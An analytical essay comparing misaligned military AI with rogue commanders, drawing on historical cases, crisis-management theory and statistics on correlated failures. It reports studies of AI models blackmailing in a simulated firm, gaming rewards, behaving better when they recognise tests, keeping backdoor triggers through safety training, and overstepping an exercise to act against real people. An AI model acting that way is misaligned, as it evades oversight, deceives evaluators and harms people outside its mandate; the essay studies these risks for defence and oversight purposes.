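# Misaligned military AI and the rogue commander: where the comparison fails

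## Rogue commanders, misaligned military AI and the comparison between them

A rogue commander is an officer who uses force or moves forces without orders from his state, or against them. Governments have dealt with such officers for as long as they have kept armies far from the capital. The lessons they learned are part of crisis management, in which leaders try to protect their interests in a confrontation without starting a war they do not want. Armed forces are now giving some of officers' work to artificial intelligence, and several writers on defense describe a system that departs from its state's intentions as another rogue commander. If they are right, governments already have most of the tools they need to deal with such a system.

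Military AI means AI that selects targets, directs weapons, runs cyber operations or advises commanders. Such a system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its state intended. Misalignment is different from making mistakes or being hacked. An unauthorized attack is a use of force that the state's leaders did not order, whether a person or a machine carried it out.

The rival that suffers such an attack sees only the damage. Attribution is working out who carried out the attack and whether anyone in authority ordered it. A disavowal is a state's statement to a rival that it did not order an attack made by its own forces. Both predate AI, and both became urgent in 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. To prevent a second attack, a government can relieve the officer of command, which means transferring his authority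 to someone else, or order a stand-down, which halts a whole class of units or systems.

### MacArthur on the Yalu

General Douglas MacArthur, the officer most Americans would name first as a rogue commander, is a poor example of one. He commanded the United Nations forces in Korea until President Harry Truman dismissed him in April 1951. In *Presidential Control of Force*, the political scientist Alexander George (1967) drew on earlier work by the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt to compare MacArthur's conduct with his written instructions, and concluded that MacArthur had not exceeded them.

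MacArthur's landing at Inchon in September 1950 routed the North Korean army, and this success led Truman's administration to take up the new and much larger aim of unifying Korea. On October 8 Truman approved instructions that, if major Chinese units appeared, MacArthur was to continue as long as "in your judgment" his forces had a reasonable chance of success. Chinese troops appeared at the end of October, fought several sharp actions and broke contact. The National Security Council reviewed the directive on November 9 and left it unchanged.

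By mid-November the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were worried about how widely MacArthur had scattered his columns, and they seem to have agreed that his orders should change. None of them told the president. "No one went to Truman because everyone thought someone else should go," as Neustadt put it. Late that month MacArthur advanced toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. The Chinese attacked in force, and the longest retreat in American history followed.

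A stricter judge could count one of MacArthur's acts as disobedience. In October he lifted a restriction that had kept American ground troops away from the Chinese border. The Joint Chiefs objected, but let the order stand after they were told that military necessity required it. A breach that superiors know about and tolerate is hard to distinguish from permission. Truman dismissed MacArthur five months after the retreat. According to George, he did so because MacArthur had repeatedly taken his disagreements to the public, not because he had violated military directives or disagreed with Washington in private. Under the definition above, MacArthur was therefore not a rogue commander on the Yalu.

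Truman's broad delegation to MacArthur caused the harm. "You pick your man, you've got to back him up," Truman told Neustadt years later. Once Chinese forces were in Korea, Truman could regain control only by taking back discretion he had already given MacArthur or by persuading him to see the war as Washington did, and he did neither. George thought there would probably have been time to pull the columns back if anyone had asked. Truman watched strategy and tactics closely for the rest of the war. Someone who stays within his instructions can evidently cause the kind of disaster that states usually blame on disobedience, and an inspector who looked only for disobedience would have found no fault with MacArthur.

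### Mukden, 1931

The Mukden Incident was a real case of military disobedience. The Kwantung Army was the Japanese force that guarded Japan's leased territory and railway in Manchuria, in northeastern China. On the night of September 18, 1931, a group of its officers, led by Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, arranged a small explosion beside the railway near the city of Mukden (now Shenyang), blamed Chinese soldiers for it and attacked the Chinese garrison. By morning they held the city. Their commander, General Honjō Shigeru, was by most accounts not part of the plot, but he endorsed the operation once it was under way.

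The army's leaders in Tokyo had some warning and had sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to Mukden to restrain the plotters. Tatekawa sympathized with them and spent the evening at a restaurant while they went ahead. On September 19 the cabinet resolved not to widen the fighting. Two days later the Japanese army in Korea sent troops across the border to help, without the required sanction from the emperor, and the cabinet then agreed to pay for them. The government fell in December. By the following March the army had set up a puppet state, Manchukuo. Nobody court-martialed Itagaki or Ishiwara, and both became generals.

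This is the hard case for anyone who holds that states knew how to manage rogue commanders. Tokyo had a chain of command, the legal power to dismiss officers and months in which to use it, but it lacked people along the chain who wanted to. The plotters' convictions were common among officers in Tokyo and Korea, so a man sent to stop them was quite likely to help them instead. Engineers call it correlated failure when many units fail together because of a shared cause. They usually apply the term to machines, such as a thousand copies of the same model, but officers who came up through the same schools and read the same pamphlets can fail that way too. A fair comparison between officers and AI therefore cannot assume that the human army is loyal except for one rogue officer.

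### What leaders need in a crisis

George's reason for going back over Korea was to explain what American presidents did differently afterwards. His main exhibit was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which President John F. Kennedy forced the Soviet Union to withdraw nuclear missiles from Cuba. From published accounts of the debates among Kennedy's advisers George extracted seven requirements for the controlled use of force, in this order:

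1. The president authorizes each military step, and he or his delegate can monitor it and change it as events unfold.
2. Each step demonstrates resolve clearly and fits the specific demand, so that the opponent infers neither a larger aim nor a willingness to settle for much less.
3. The forces involved can do the job with high confidence, in small numbers and with little collateral damage.
4. No step puts the opponent under urgent pressure to escalate.
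5. Diplomacy accompanies the military action.
6. Operations include real pauses, in which the opponent can assess what has happened and reflect on the proposals addressed to him, without "noise" from other actions.
7. No step looks like the start of large-scale war.

Kennedy's advisers used these tests, in effect, to sort what George called gross military capabilities from usable options. The United States had plenty of aircraft to bomb the missile sites. But planners could not promise to destroy every missile, and the raid would have grown into a massive bombardment and killed Russians. George found that the air strike failed five of the seven requirements. The naval blockade that Kennedy chose looked feeble by comparison, and George rated it weak or uncertain on the second and fourth requirements. But Kennedy could carry it out one step at a time and pause between steps.

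Presidential control and pauses are the two requirements most relevant to unauthorized attacks. A rogue commander violates the first and tends to prevent the second, because the rival mistakes the unplanned attack for a deliberate signal and responds to it. A military AI could formally satisfy presidential control, with every step falling within some standing authorization, but act too fast to allow any pause.

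The list has a narrow base: one crisis, seen mostly through the recollections of people close to Kennedy. George himself thought the circumstances had been favorable, and warned that beyond a certain point military operations acquire a momentum that nobody can perfectly control. Still, the ideas traveled. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, surveyed Chinese research on the subject and found that it "more or less endorses" the principles American experts developed during the Cold War, often by explicit borrowing. By 2007 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Chinese foundation had agreed on eight of them:

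- communicate with the adversary clearly and constantly;
- keep goals limited;
- keep military options flexible and respond symmetrically;
- avoid ideological positions and moralizing;
- exercise restraint even under provocation;
- issue no ultimatums, and leave the other side a face-saving way to back down;
- break large issues into smaller ones;
- anticipate unintended consequences.

The eight principles overlap widely with George's requirements on aims, diplomacy and escalation. None of them matches his first requirement, control of one's own forces, perhaps because the list concerns conduct toward an adversary. Johnston does cite a later study from the People's Liberation Army, China's military, that would require forces in a border dispute to get permission from the highest leaders before operating outside China's boundaries. Two Chinese specialists hold that the usual principles no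 longer apply once "core interests" are threatened, and Johnston saw considerable tension between the principles and some of the army's operational concepts. Washington and Beijing describe crisis management in similar terms, which would be of some help if one of them had to explain an attack it did not order, but it is less certain that they practice it in similar ways.

### How training produces the wrong aim

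An officer's own war aim can come from his convictions, ambitions or friends. A machine's would come from how engineers build it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a good short account of this for military readers. Engineers write explicit rules for conventional software and can trace what it will do. They train a neural network on data instead, adjusting as many as trillions of numerical parameters, and they cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave in a situation it has not encountered.

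An AI system can acquire the wrong aim from the way its success is measured. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. Training rewarded good ratings, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, and it occurs when a system satisfies the measure without doing the task. Code-writing models do something similar when they exploit a loophole to pass automated checks.

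A system can also become misaligned when the measure used to train it is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and continued to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right. As long as the coin stayed in its usual place, that goal and the intended one produced identical behavior, so no score could have distinguished them. CNAS describes a hypothetical military system trained for tactical success without regard for escalation or strategic stability. Such a system would presumably do very well in exercises.

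Misalignment differs from the failures that weapons testers are used to. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot air-defense battery let an Iraqi Scud missile through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Those systems were unreliable, but they were not pursuing a wrong aim. An unreliable system is like an incompetent officer, a hacked system is like an officer in the enemy's pay, and a misaligned system is like an officer who uses his command to pursue his own aims.

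CNAS gives several reasons for distinguishing misalignment from unreliability. Greater capability fixes incompetence, but it makes a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong aim. Testing may not reveal that aim, since it can coincide with the intended one until the system is in the field. The system's errors also add up in one direction instead of cancelling out, and it may resist correction. Misalignment is harder to separate from hacking, because a compromised model can behave much like a misaligned one and many of the same tools detect both. But ordinary training can produce misalignment without any enemy involvement.

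Neither the arm nor the coin-seeking agent deceived anyone knowingly. Large language models differ because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of goals, strategies and lies. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed leading models in a simulated firm where they could read an executive's email and learn of his affair and their own planned decommissioning. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the setup unrealistic, with some reason, and CNAS acknowledges that misbehavior in actual use had so far been milder than in experiments.

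Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed it more than 80 percent of the time on some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with that awareness, misaligned behavior became more common. Officers also behave well at inspections, but the people choosing an officer for a major command can also look at his twenty years of service, whereas a new model has little record beyond its test results.

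It is unclear how much of this applies to weapons. CNAS's evidence on language models comes from laboratories and commercial use, and it found only limited research on whether military settings change a model's propensities. It guesses that they make the problem worse. War produces novel situations, and the enemy deliberately creates more. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while soldiers need systems that keep secrets, deceive the enemy and support the use of force, but only when properly authorized.

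### What armed forces field and plan

Most military AI now in service is far from being a commander. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes American systems as mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The best known is the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. It has relied mainly on image recognition, though it recently added large language models, and it has sharply increased the pace of targeting in the war with Iran.

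Drones are less independent than their reputation suggests. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, and most are only as effective as their pilots. One Ukrainian firm sells a $300 module that adds AI guidance to a drone. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a drone with terminal guidance can keep flying toward the target the pilot has already selected. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Every system still needs at least one human pilot, and swarms remain immature. These drones can kill the wrong people, but they have very little room to pursue aims of their own.

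The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out in a January 9 memorandum to become an "AI-first" force. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which gives no model time to build up much of a service record. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth says the department has to accept "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is the greater danger. As CNAS points out, the memorandum does not define alignment, so the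 risk he accepted could be anything from a biased answer to a system whose goals conflict with its operators'.

In June President Donald Trump signed a further memorandum on AI in national security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists among the memorandum's aims that fielded systems be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability under the chain of command. This standard is sensible, but the underlying terms are not settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

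Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the forces. The last new command of this rank was Space Command in 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

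For now, the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027, as the target for an initial capability and January 7 as the deadline for sending the president a candidate for commander. As a new unified command, it also needs authorization from Congress, and its start-up money is to come from a bill whose passage was in doubt in October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). A smaller, regional body with nearly the same name already exists, which U.S. Southern Command announced in April in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts put the 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at about $54 billion, up from roughly $226 million.

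CNAS reports that China's People's Liberation Army has also been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems.

### Insubordination by algorithm

At least two groups of writers compare misaligned military AI to disobedient officers, and they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, use the comparison as a warning. Writing at the US National Defense University, they respond to a technology columnist who praised the "emergent intelligent behavior" of commercial AI agents. Emergence is a problem in an army, they argue, because a system that does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed its commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They add that a human commander can adjust the pace of action, whereas systems built for speed may fall into cycles of action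 and reaction. Annett and Giordano recommend using AI to support human judgment and not letting it command.

The phrase is good, but it covers too much. Unanticipated behavior may serve the commander's intent very well, or it may be a plain mistake. Insubordination implies that an officer understood the order and chose to do otherwise. The agent that ran past the coin had no order to defy. Accusing current language models of insubordination at least makes sense, which is the uncomfortable part of the CNAS account.

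*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) bases a proposal on the comparison. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, wants the Pentagon to organize AI agents as subordinates instead of treating them as tools. It would put them in units under human commanders, qualify them on real missions, give them the commander's intent and let them carry on when communications fail. Nichols draws on experience with a home laboratory in Maryland, where several dozen agents search for underpriced computer hardware. Nichols acknowledges that this setting differs from a battlefield, and would stop short of letting such units use physical weapons.

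The June memorandum ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that the systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols infers that the systems must be subordinates, since only something with discretion can respect anything. This argument is weak, because the drafters' choice of verb is thin evidence about machines. Nichols makes a more interesting claim in passing, that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts. If so, fear of unreliable officers is itself a reason to field military AI.

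The comparison holds for delegation. An officer and an AI agent both receive authority to act in circumstances their superior cannot foresee, and the superior may find it hard to take that authority back. MacArthur probably valued unifying Korea more than Washington did, and he was allowed to use his own judgment. A system trained to win battles without regard to escalation would be in much the same position if its orders were as loose as those of October 8. In both cases, the superior can address part of the problem by giving narrower instructions and keeping advisers who will report bad news. The superior also remains responsible. Truman, to his credit, said of the march to the Yalu, "That was my decision", and Nichols wants no human to be able to escape responsibility by blaming an agent.

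But Nichols also concedes that, although a commander can pull a failed agent from its mission, the agent "has no career to end" and the law can find no guilty mind in it. Agents can also fail together, because many of them may run on the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. However, Nichols expects that someone who finds a flaw in one copy can look for it and repair it in all of them, which no army has ever been able to do with its officers.

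These concessions touch two of the four features of human officers that made rogues manageable, in the cases where governments did manage them:

- Rogues were few. A government usually faced one officer or one unit, with the rest of its forces still obedient and available to contain the damage. At Mukden that was no longer so, and the rest of the system gave way as well.
- They shared norms with their opponents. Officers on both sides had similar ideas of what a warning, a surrender or an outrage was, and even a disobedient one was likely to stop somewhere his enemy could predict.
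- Their governments could relieve them of command. Dismissal ended an officer's authority and put a successor in his place, and the prospect of it kept others in line, provided that someone was willing to sign the order.
- They acted slowly. Troops took days to march and hours to deploy, which gave superiors time to find out what was happening and rivals time to ask.

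## One officer or many copies: how failures spread through a force

Officers usually go rogue one at a time because their motives are personal. One officer may resent headquarters while another under the same orders does not. Officers who want to act together have to find one another and talk, and their plans can leak, which is how Tokyo got some warning of the Mukden Incident. Their subordinates may also resist. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) describes subordinates' freedom to question, delay or refuse an order as a safety valve, and warns that automation removes it.

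Copies of an AI model can fail together without coordinating. Because they share the same weights, one situation can set off the same bad response in all of them, and there are no messages between them to intercept. The copies won't behave identically, because language models choose their words partly at random and no two copies see exactly the same data. For example, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left real internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

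Nine in 43 is still a far higher rate than one rogue officer in an army. At that rate, if 100 copies had been given that exercise on the same morning, about 21 would have gone beyond their instructions.

### A hundred units with a 1 percent chance of failure

Suppose a force has 100 units, each with a 1 percent chance of making an unauthorized attack during a crisis. The average is one failure per crisis whether or not the failures are correlated, but the more correlated they are, the more they cluster in the same crises.

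If the units fail independently, none fail in about 37 percent of crises, and only one or two fail in most of the rest. Ten or more fail in about one in 13 million crises. If the units share every failure, all 100 attack in 1 percent of crises and none fail in the other 99 percent.

Real forces fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation, r, which is 0 when one unit's failure reveals nothing about another's and 1 when either all fail or none does. For n units that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

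np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent units. The bracket adds rp(1−p) for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of units. With 100 units and a 1 percent failure rate, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.0 when r is 0, 3.3 when r is 0.1 and 9.9 when r is 1. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below about 3 percent of the force, however large the force is.

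A small correlation can make the worst cases much worse, but r alone is not enough to tell how much. Two forces of 100 units can have the same 1 percent failure rate and the same r of 0.1 and still fail differently. In the first force, the chance of failure varies between crises (here following a beta distribution, a standard choice for an uncertain probability), and within each crisis the units fail independently. Ten or more units then fail in about 3 percent of crises, several hundred thousand times as often as if the units were fully independent, but all 100 practically never fail together. In the second force, the units act independently in nine crises out of ten, and in the tenth either all fail or none do, with the usual 1 percent chance that all fail. Ten or more units fail in only about one crisis in 1,000, but in those crises all 100 attack.

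Correlation can reduce risk. If a single unauthorized attack is enough to start a war, leaders should care most about the chance of at least one, which is 63 percent for the independent units and only 1 percent for units that share every failure. Shared failure is worse for a government that counts on the rest of its force to contain the damage, as governments with one rogue officer usually could. It is also harder to learn about from experience. A fleet that fails all at once in 1 percent of crises has a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred of them without an incident. Over the same hundred crises, a hundred independent officers with the same individual failure rate would cause about a hundred incidents, enough to reveal the problem.

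The same arithmetic applies to checking. Armed forces guard against bad decisions by having a second person look at them, and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the best-known case. If two checkers each miss a fraction p of errors, they both miss the same error with probability

p² + rp(1−p)

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.25 percent of errors get past both, so the second checker cuts missed errors by a factor of twenty. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, about 2.6 percent get past both, so the second checker only roughly halves them.

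### Twenty-seven programs for missile defense

Engineers once hoped to get r close to zero by having different people write separate versions of the same software. In this method, called N-version programming, the versions run side by side and the system takes the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea on a missile-defense problem. Twenty-seven students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a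 reference program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 130 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence.

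The common faults the researchers first analyzed all turned up at both universities, so shared teachers did not explain the result. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who have never met make mistakes on the same parts.

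Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they are useless. No more than eight of their 27 programs ever failed at once, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in all one million tests. Few buyers would pay for 27 versions, though. The experiment also used only one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misdescribed what they had done.

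### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text and use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Models' errors may therefore be growing more alike as the models improve.

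Shared errors limit how much a committee of models can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions.

A commander's judgments resemble forecasts more than exam answers, and models' errors seem to be even more correlated on forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. The OpenAI model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

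Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet against one another on questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 40 copies were no more accurate than markets with five. Part of the cause was a late stage of training that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

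Instructions can make the copies somewhat less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave the ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. A staff that assigns one copy to argue against the plan may benefit somewhat, though less than it would from a human officer who stubbornly disagrees.

Average correlations like these can understate how often everything fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while the correlations between pairs implied about 2.3 percent. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails, as the two imaginary forces above illustrate. Only 17 problems account for the 5.2 percent, so the true gap between the two figures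 could be much smaller or larger.

All these studies counted wrong answers rather than unauthorized attacks, and a model that misremembers Colombian law is not misaligned. Military planners can still take a warning from them. Copies of a model and related models agreed most where their training had left them wrong. Training can also produce unintended aims, and these models might share those too.

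### Teams that leave the check to someone else

Agents can fail together even when each would have behaved well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single AI agent, and a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how far to trade lives against money. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

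Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower, on average, than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and five points or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Tests of a single agent evidently do not predict how a team will behave, and a team that behaves well on one task may not do so on the next.

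Much of the trouble came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own module. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents explained the harm away or left it to a colleague. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

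The obvious remedies, group chats and mutual review, did not reliably bring the teams back to the standard of a single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The study covered only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the transcripts, so the percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. That pattern is still worrying for anyone planning to have AI agents check one another, because the formula for two checkers assumes that the first stays as careful after the second is added, and these agents became less careful.

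People also wait for someone else to act. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Truman's advisers behaved much like the coders when each waited, in November 1950, for someone else to go to the president.

Human forces also fail together for reasons unrelated to divided work. At Mukden, shared convictions were enough to make the officers fail together. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in about half of France's infantry divisions refused to attack. They had no central leadership, but they had all been through the same war. If officers' failures correlated as weakly as forecasters' errors do, at 0.1 to 0.3, the force of 100 units would have a standard deviation of 3.3 to 5.5 failures, against 1.0 if the officers were independent. AI copies would be more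 prone to failing together than real officers, but the difference is smaller than a comparison with independent officers suggests.

### Testing one copy and repairing them all

Identical copies are easier to test than officers. A tester can put one copy through thousands of simulated crises before anyone gives it a weapon, and the result applies to every other copy. If it fails in none of 300 representative trials, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. The Japanese army had no comparable way to test Ishiwara before posting him to Manchuria.

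Investigators can also rerun an incident. After the July hacking exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues placed Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the same test and asked it what the exercise allowed (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). A repair can go to every copy at once, as Nichols expects.

This argument is strong for narrow systems. An image-recognition program cannot tell a test range from a battlefield, and testers who move the coin will catch an agent that has learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. The argument is weaker for the large language models that armed forces want for planning and command, because these models can often distinguish a test from real use.

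*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each major developer did best. Models also raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

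Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and another which found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness was measured.

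The newest models give more cause for worry. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the researcher added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher spent a few days on this one environment and calls the work tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent in three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.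 One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the tester's 300 clean trials are little evidence of how it will behave in war. Every copy can recognize a test equally well, so the whole fleet can pass and then fail together in its first real crisis.

The reverse confusion, mistaking real people for simulated ones, may be more dangerous for weapons. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Soldiers spend most of their careers in exercises that imitate war as closely as possible. A model trained on such exercises would have good reason to mistake a real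 war for another exercise.

Retraining may also fail to remove a fault. CNAS cites experiments in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. In later work on reward hacking, models given safety training seemed aligned on prompts similar to those used in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. Engineers can send a patch like that to every copy in an afternoon, but every copy will still have the fault, and the engineers may be less watchful afterwards.

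### Buying from two developers

CNAS recommends that agencies using AI in sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. If one model or model family dominates, its misalignment could be a single point of failure for the whole force. The government could also use the second developer's model to check the first, if the second model is nearly as capable and really independent.

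Its independence is hard to predict. The table applies the formula for two checkers to correlations from the studies above and from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which found almost no relation between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks. The studies measured different kinds of error, so the right-hand column is only a rough guide.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Errors both miss, if each misses 5% |
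|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Claude and Gemini, 62 tasks (*Response drift across frontier large language models*) | 0.12 | 0.8% |
| Different developers, hard exam questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 2.1% |
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 3.5% |
| Different developers, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 3.9% |
| Identical in every failure | 1 | 5% |

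*Response drift* puts the correlation between Claude and Gemini at 0.12, while *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts it at 0.74. The tasks differ, and the model versions may too, so neither figure applies to the two companies' models in general. A buyer would have to measure the correlation on the work the models will do.

Changing developers may also achieve less than changing models. In Chen's data, errors on hard exam questions correlated at 0.40 between models from the same developer and at 0.38 between models from different ones. Begin and colleagues found a much larger drop, from 0.68 between copies of one model to 0.40 between models from different families. Most of the benefit seems to come from not using the same model twice. Labels are not a perfect guide to whether two models are different. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong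 answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although neither company had publicly described any connection.

None of this measures misaligned conduct, for which there is less evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found the strongest problems in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other providers. CNAS notes that developers are trying different alignment techniques, which is a reason to hope that their models will fail in different ways. CNAS also suggests that the failures might share a cause, because every large model has probably been trained on many stories in which a military AI turns on its operators.

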